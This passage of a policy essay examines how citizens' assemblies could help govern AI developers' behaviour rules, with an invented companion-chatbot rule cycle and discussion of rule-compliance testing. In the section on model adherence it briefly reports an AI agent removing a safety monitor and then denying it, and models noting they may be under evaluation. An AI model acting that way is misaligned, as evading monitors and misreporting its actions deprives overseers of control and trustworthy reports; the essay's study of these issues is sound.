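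An agenda council would work mainly before each revision of the behaviour rules, when the developer decides which parts to reopen. OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of prompts shaped the feedback it got in 2025. In Ostbelgien, former panel members choose topics for others, and South Korea is trying something similar. Its new standing climate assembly has 200 members in its first round, and a 20-member planning group of randomly selected citizens helps choose what they discuss, according to Mehr Demokratie's *The citizens’ assembly that is here to stay*. These cases show that citizens can help set an agenda, but not that they choose better questions than officials would.

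An AI council would find it harder than a citizens' council to know what to ask about, because residents can see a housing shortage for themselves, while users see only their own conversations with a chatbot. The developer would have to give the council regular summaries of complaints, disputed refusals and planned features. It would also have to let the council word the question, including on subjects the developer would rather avoid.

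Staggered renewal would help the council keep track of rules that change substantially. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version reorganised around five core values. A council that had just replaced all its members would struggle to tell whether the new version kept a promise from the year before.

The evidence for staggering is mostly from Ostbelgien, where it kept some experienced members on the council but did not stop the secretariat from becoming very influential. Staggering also requires enough panel members who want to continue, and these may be unusually keen on AI. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* reports that some teams found people recruited online to be more optimistic about AI, and that this optimism was associated with more support for how models behaved. An AI council should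 therefore balance its draws by attitude to AI as well as by age and gender, and include people who never use a chatbot.

### Answering recommendations and drafting rules

A developer with a duty to respond would do so in the notes it publishes with each new version of its rules. For every recommendation, the notes would state whether the company accepts it, why, and where any change appears. OpenAI came close to this in 2025, when it published the changes it would adopt and the areas where it had decided against changes. But it did so voluntarily, and its own staff had written the proposals.

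In Ostbelgien, the duty to answer recommendations produces reasons that citizens can dispute, but its effect on decisions is unproven. To help show whether a panel changes its decisions, a developer should file a dated, confidential list of its plans before each panel meets. If a document states broad values, a company can accept a recommendation, leave the text as it is and claim that the values already cover it. The company's answer should therefore commit it to a specific, testable change in the model's behaviour. If it misses the deadline, the recommendation should be adopted automatically, as at level 2.

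Joint drafting would come just before the formal answer. In Paris, citizens agreed the text with officials, and Chwalisz attributes the result to political support, skilled facilitation and enough time. OpenAI's researchers did this stage without the participants in 2025. A panel should publish its own version first, to guard against staff removing demanding proposals.

A panel drafting rules for an AI model would have a big advantage over one drafting a city bill, because it could test its drafts before voting, which Paris couldn't do with its homelessness measures. A developer can put a draft rule into a model's instructions and show the panel that afternoon how the model responds. If the rule makes the model preachy, members can rewrite it. This test is only an approximation, because a model may follow a rule differently after training on it. Anthropic's 2023 experiment shows that developers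 can train a model on text that comes from the public, so a panel could ask for a second test of the trained model before release.

### Between revisions

Much of what a chatbot does depends on small choices that don't justify a full panel, such as how to word a refusal or a reminder to take a break. A trained group like Toronto's could advise on several of these in a day, though there is little proof that Toronto's planners acted on the advice. Continuous advice could easily become free user testing. To prevent this, the group should be able to refuse a question or refer a bigger one to the agenda council, and the developer should publish the advice before it decides.

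Users could read a public statement, modelled on Oregon's, of what a panel had found, how many members agreed and what the developer had refused to do. Oregon's statements could sway readers but reached too few voters. A developer could largely solve that problem by showing the statement inside the product.

Readers also need a decision to make, which is harder to arrange. Oregon's voters had a ballot to fill in, but most users can't vote on a model's rules. A panel's statement would therefore be most useful when someone is choosing a product or a setting, such as when a parent is deciding whether to let a child use a companion chatbot. The statement should come from the panel without editing by the company, which has an obvious interest in how its product sounds at that moment.

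### One rule, from question to check

The following example of a cycle is invented and set in one country. The developer of a companion chatbot, which is designed to act as a friend, has agreed to host a council of 24 members and to answer its panels.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | The council chooses the question: how should a companion chatbot treat a teenager who has come to rely on it? |
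| February and March | Organisers send 12,000 invitations and fill 48 seats, 12 of them with 14- to 17-year-olds |
| 10 April to 5 June | The panel meets on five Saturdays and publishes its recommendations |
| 12 and 19 June | Panel members and the developer's staff work on the wording |
| 18 August | Deadline for the developer's written answer, 60 days after the last drafting session |
| 1 October | The revised rules take effect |
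| February 2028 | An outside evaluator tests the model |
| April 2028 | The council and the developer discuss the results in public |

If 3 per cent of invitations produce a volunteer, the organisers have 360 people for 48 seats. The panel hears from teenagers who use AI companions, a child psychologist, a parents' group, the developer's staff and a critic of the company. Participants in OpenAI's 2025 exercise had no such chance to weigh one concern against another. OpenAI gives the example of people judging erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance.

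One recommendation is that when a teenager wants to end a conversation, the companion should say goodbye and not try to keep them talking. This is complicated by the fact that the developer can only estimate users' ages. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are teenagers, and the developer's system recognises 90 of them but also mistakes 90 of the 900 adults for teenagers. Half of the users it treats as teenagers would then be adults.

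Whether that matters depends on the rule. A plain goodbye barely inconveniences an adult, so the panel asks for the rule to apply to everyone. It would have been more cautious about a rule that alerts a parent. During drafting, staff object that some adults enjoy stories in which a character begs them to stay. The panel's published version covers all users, but the joint text lets adults who have proved their age switch the rule off. The developer accepts the joint text in its August answer and has to justify the exception in writing. Members who still disagree can attach their own statement.

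The panel also sets a target that the companion should try to prolong no more than 5 per cent of goodbyes. Before the rule takes effect, the evaluator runs 500 scripted conversations in which a simulated teenager says goodbye, and the companion tries to keep the teenager talking in 90 of them (18 per cent). In February 2028 it does so in 20 of 500 (4 per cent). The improvement is clear, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the February result runs from about 2.6 to 6.1 per cent, so the test can't establish that the companion meets the target. The council asks for a larger test and a sample of real conversations from users who agree to share them.

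Someone also has to decide what counts as trying to prolong a conversation. "I'll miss you" might be friendly or manipulative. The panel could write the criteria and let a model apply them. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) tested this approach at OpenAI in *CoVal*. They collected criteria for good answers from about 1,000 people, then asked 982 people, mostly from the same group, to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. When two answers had different scores, individual participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 per cent of the time. The scores matched the group's combined ranking in about three quarters of comparisons. Automated scoring is therefore a reasonable guide to a group's view but a poor guide to any one person's. Former panel members should also grade some of the conversations by hand.

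If six council members leave every January and July, 12 of the 24 who chose the question will still be there for the public session in April 2028. If the larger test shows that the developer missed the target, they can ask why. They can also ask whether the exception for adults has let teenagers through. If they don't like the answers, they can put the subject to another panel.

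## Where does the comparison with AI break down?

The companion-chatbot example assumed a single country and a developer that had agreed to answer a council. Real AI models serve people in almost every country, and their developers can ignore any council. Developers also revise their rules faster than any parliament does, and a new rule may not change how a model behaves.

### Whom would the lottery draw from?

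Ostbelgien has fewer than 80,000 residents, and its municipal registers list them. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, about 15,000 times as many, and nobody keeps a register of the people its models affect.

Population size alone is less of an obstacle than it looks, because the precision of a random sample depends almost entirely on how many people are in it. A sample of 1,000 gives a margin of error of about three percentage points for a region or for the whole world. The difficulty is sharing out a small number of seats. If organisers drew a panel of 100 at random from the world's 8.2 billion people, Denmark, with 6 million, would get a seat on about one panel in 14.

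A company could draw lots among its account holders instead. It could reach them across borders, since Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes asking 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. But a list of users leaves out people who are affected by the company's AI and have no account, such as a job applicant whose letter was screened by an employer's chatbot, or a parent who has never opened the app their child confides in. Someone with five accounts would also have five chances of being drawn.

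Organisers can manage without a register, as Toronto did by writing to random households. It may also be a mistake to look for a single world public. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a country with its own publicly backed model write the model's constitution with its citizens, and uses Denmark as the example. The model would then have a definite public and a state that answers to that public. The paper argues that commercial models are "fully accountable nowhere" because their developers want to deploy them everywhere. But a Danish constitution would apply only to the Danish model, not to commercial models such as ChatGPT, which Danes can also use.

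Their method of recording disagreement could also help commercial developers. The constitution would contain a main wording and one or more minority wordings of equal standing, each with a note of who proposed it and why. It would do this only where a disagreement persists after informed discussion, is shared by a group rather than a few individuals, and concerns values rather than facts. If panels in different countries disagreed about how a model should discuss religion with teenagers, the developer wouldn't have to choose between their views.

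A register also keeps out impostors, who could flood an open online process. In a simulation by Beltoft and colleagues, the process stayed stable even when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as good-faith members held 75 per cent of the seats on the deliberative body. If half the pool acted in bad faith, a plain lottery for a council of 24 would select at least 18 good-faith members, the required 75 per cent, only about 1 per cent of the time.

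### A host that nobody elected

Voters elect the members of Ostbelgien's parliament and can replace them if they reject a recommendation, but voters can't replace the people who make decisions at an AI company. OpenAI writes the Model Spec, sets its boundaries and trains models to respect them, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Any employee can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). A panel that only advises the company would therefore leave the decision to employees whom the public didn't elect. This is a reason to give an AI body more power than Ostbelgien's council has.

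A council may not learn that the rules have changed. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* noted that Anthropic had not publicly committed to sharing updates to its constitution. Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026, but that doesn't oblige it to publish later versions.

Elections don't protect a citizens' body very well either. After Madrid's voters replaced their city government, the new one scrapped the observatory. In one respect a company could promise more than Ostbelgien's parliament, because no constitution reserves its decisions for elected representatives. It could sign a contract with an independent foundation, pay for five years of panels in advance and owe a penalty for ending them early. Such a contract would matter most when new owners arrive. Anthropic began presenting its planned share sale to investors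 on 10 November 2026, according to its *Announcements* page, and some of those investors may see panels as an avoidable cost.

A contract with one developer doesn't bind its rivals. Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). If a panel persuades one company to stop its companion chatbot from pleading with teenagers to stay, a teenager who misses the attention can install a competitor's app in a minute, and the company loses a customer. Ostbelgien's laws also apply only within its borders, but a pupil there can't escape the smartphone ban as easily.

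Several developers could share a panel, as six companies shared Meta's forum on AI agents, and each publish its own answer. Developers that stayed away would lose nothing. Only law can bind them, and Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* explains that existing law covers little of this. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has developers submit their behaviour rules to the EU's AI Office. Developers may also have to document how well models follow the rules that bear on systemic risks, such as harmful manipulation, but probably not how well they follow the other rules. An American executive order requires models that the government buys to be truthful and open about ideological judgements.

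### Sixteen months and 72 days

Ostbelgien's parliament took sixteen months to finish dealing with the sixth panel's recommendations. AI developers work on a shorter schedule. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 and announcements page, and from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, *Changelog* and post on the October revision. They leave out other models that both companies released in between.

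| Date in 2026 | Developer | Release or revision |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | Anthropic | New constitution |
| 28 May | Anthropic | System card for Claude Opus 4.8 |
| 9 July | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Model Spec revised, including its principles on relationships with teenagers |
| 29 October | OpenAI | Model Spec reorganised around five values |
| 5 November | OpenAI | GPT-6 Cyber |
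| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 |

The two Model Spec revisions came 72 days apart. If OpenAI kept up that pace, it would revise the document six more times in sixteen months.

But the sixteen months included a long period when the authorities carried out what parliament had accepted. Parliament answered the seventh panel in only 77 days. A developer that answered as quickly would be about one revision behind, which is tolerable.

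The time before the answer is harder to shorten. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, but the invented cycle took more than seven months from choosing the question to the developer's answer, so the company could easily rewrite a rule while a panel was still discussing it. The August revision, for example, changed guidance on almost the same subject as the invented panel's. A developer could agree not to change a passage while a panel works on it, except in an emergency, and to explain any exception to the members.

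Panels can also choose questions that stay relevant for longer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the October text similar to the previous one in philosophy and practice, with the same red lines and essentially the same order for ranking conflicting instructions. But OpenAI had changed the rule on controlling side effects so that users could override it. It had also removed sections on loving humanity and being curious as part of retiring what it called style guidance, a label Mowshowitz disputed. A panel could usefully spend a year on how careful an AI agent should be about side effects, even if the examples in the text changed several times during that year.

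### Does the model follow the new rule?

A visitor to Ostbelgien can check whether a care home has set up its council of relatives, but a new sentence in the Model Spec is evidence only of what OpenAI intends. Chan warns that developers could respond to public input by changing their rules without changing their models.

An AI model can depart from its developer's written rules without any bad faith on the developer's part. OpenAI gives four reasons why its models depart from the Model Spec. Training may lag behind the latest text, it can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and it can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new circumstances. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* includes a similar warning. That document also applies only to the company's mainline, general-access models, so a panel would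 have to ask whether its rule covers the specialised ones.

Some departures from intended behavior are serious. Constantin reports that, a week before the October revision, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists a report from the same month on unintended actions by Claude in evaluations and internal use.

The broadest published scores for how well OpenAI's models follow its Model Spec come from the company itself. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested six models with 596 prompts on 225 clauses of the Spec. In one test, the developer's instructions allow only one haiku per reply, the user asks for three, and the model passes only if it writes one. The oldest model, GPT-4o, complied in 72 per cent of tests, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 per cent, and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 per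 cent. GPT-5 Thinking graded all the answers, including its own, though the researchers checked the grading guides against human judgements.

These scores don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers didn't weight the prompts by how common or important each situation is. They are even less informative about any single rule, because each clause had fewer than three prompts on average. A model that breaks a rule 10 per cent of the time would pass three independent tests in a row 73 per cent of the time. A tester would need 29 conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one breach, or 299 if the model broke the rule only 1 per cent of the time. A panel should therefore ask for a test of its own rule rather than rely on an overall score.

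Outside researchers have found gaps too. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) audited 16 models with 2,360 prompts. When each developer's own model judged the answers, Anthropic's models followed their company's rules 82 per cent of the time, OpenAI's 76 per cent and Google's 64 per cent. Google's figure deserves the least weight because the rules used for Google came from a 2022 project called Sparrow, and Chan considers it unclear whether they still apply. All the models audited are now old, so the audit is better evidence that gaps exist than of how large they are now.

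A low score can also result from a flawed rule. OpenAI required its models to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give disclaimers and only generic advice. The automated judges failed several models for explaining how to perform CPR, even though the explanation could have saved someone's life. A panel would want to read some of the failed answers before demanding more training.

Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model adhered to the constitution better than Sonnet 4.6 did, but was also much more likely to remark that it might be under evaluation. Care homes also tidy up before inspections, so inspectors sometimes arrive unannounced. The sample of real conversations that the invented council requested would serve the same purpose for a chatbot.

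Testing has to continue after release. In July 2025 an unauthorised change to the standing instructions of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to make frequent antisemitic comments. Chan recommends that developers regularly publish how well their released models follow the rules and keep a public list of serious violations. A council could then record separately whether the developer accepted a recommendation, changed the text and changed the model's behaviour.

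### Where AI is easier to govern

Carrying out Ostbelgien's care recommendations depended on money, staff and the cooperation of each care home, whereas a developer can retrain a model and change its behaviour for all its users at once. A bad rule would spread just as fast, but the developer can withdraw it within weeks. A panel unsure about a rule could therefore recommend a three-month trial, which would be hard for a city to do with a new road.

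Besides trying out its drafts, a panel could ask the developer to train two versions of a model before release, one with the panel's rule and one without, and compare their answers in the same 500 conversations. Nobody can run a similar test in Ostbelgien to see what its schools would have done without the panels that called for smartphone restrictions. The experiment would isolate the effect of the rule's text on the model's answers, but it wouldn't show whether the developer had planned to adopt the rule anyway.

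Outsiders can repeat many such tests. Ahmed and colleagues used published rules and could give the same prompts to models from six companies, which is much cheaper than inspecting every care home in a region.

Tests can also help a council find its next question. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes more than 300,000 scenarios in which two values conflict, such as honesty and kindness, which the researchers gave to twelve models. In scenarios where the models disagreed most, violations of the published rules were 5 to 13 times as frequent. The researchers also found principles that contradict each other and passages too vague to separate good answers from bad ones. They suggest that developers clarify the rules that cause the most disagreement. A council could ask for a list of these rules and pick out the conflicts that need public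 judgement more than clearer wording.

Ostbelgien can have only one rule for building on a given field, but an AI developer can offer two versions of a contested rule as settings. Beltoft and colleagues suggest using minority wordings this way where they suit a particular use. Users can reasonably choose how bluntly a chatbot gives feedback, but they shouldn't get to choose the rule where other people bear the harm, such as when someone wants help harassing a neighbour.

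### What design can fix and what needs law

Careful design could ease most of these obstacles for a willing developer. An unwilling one is a matter for legislators.

| Obstacle | What a developer or organiser could do | What needs public law |
|---|---|---|
| No register of affected people | Hold national lotteries that include non-users | Let organisers draw names from population registers |
| The company can end the body | Sign a long contract and pay in advance | Require the company to keep a body |
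| Rivals ignore the result | Share a panel with willing rivals | Put the same duty on every large developer |
| Rules change during a panel | Leave the passage under discussion alone | Probably nothing |
| The text changes but the model doesn't | Publish a test for each accepted recommendation | Give outside evaluators access and penalise false reports |

Verification is the least clear-cut of these. A law can punish a company for publishing a false score, but Chan points out that pressure to score well could also lead developers to write vaguer rules or leave out difficult ones. Writing a vague rule is legal, so a measurable target like the invented panel's is the better safeguard.

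A government that can order panels by law may try to influence what chatbots say about it. The law could limit this by setting only the procedure, such as the lottery, the reasoned answer and the test, and leaving the content of the rules to panels and developers. It would still help people in large markets more than people in small ones. The EU is a large enough market to make a global developer hold panels for its residents. A small country that tried the same might lose the developer, and its residents would then get a say only if the company chose to invite them.
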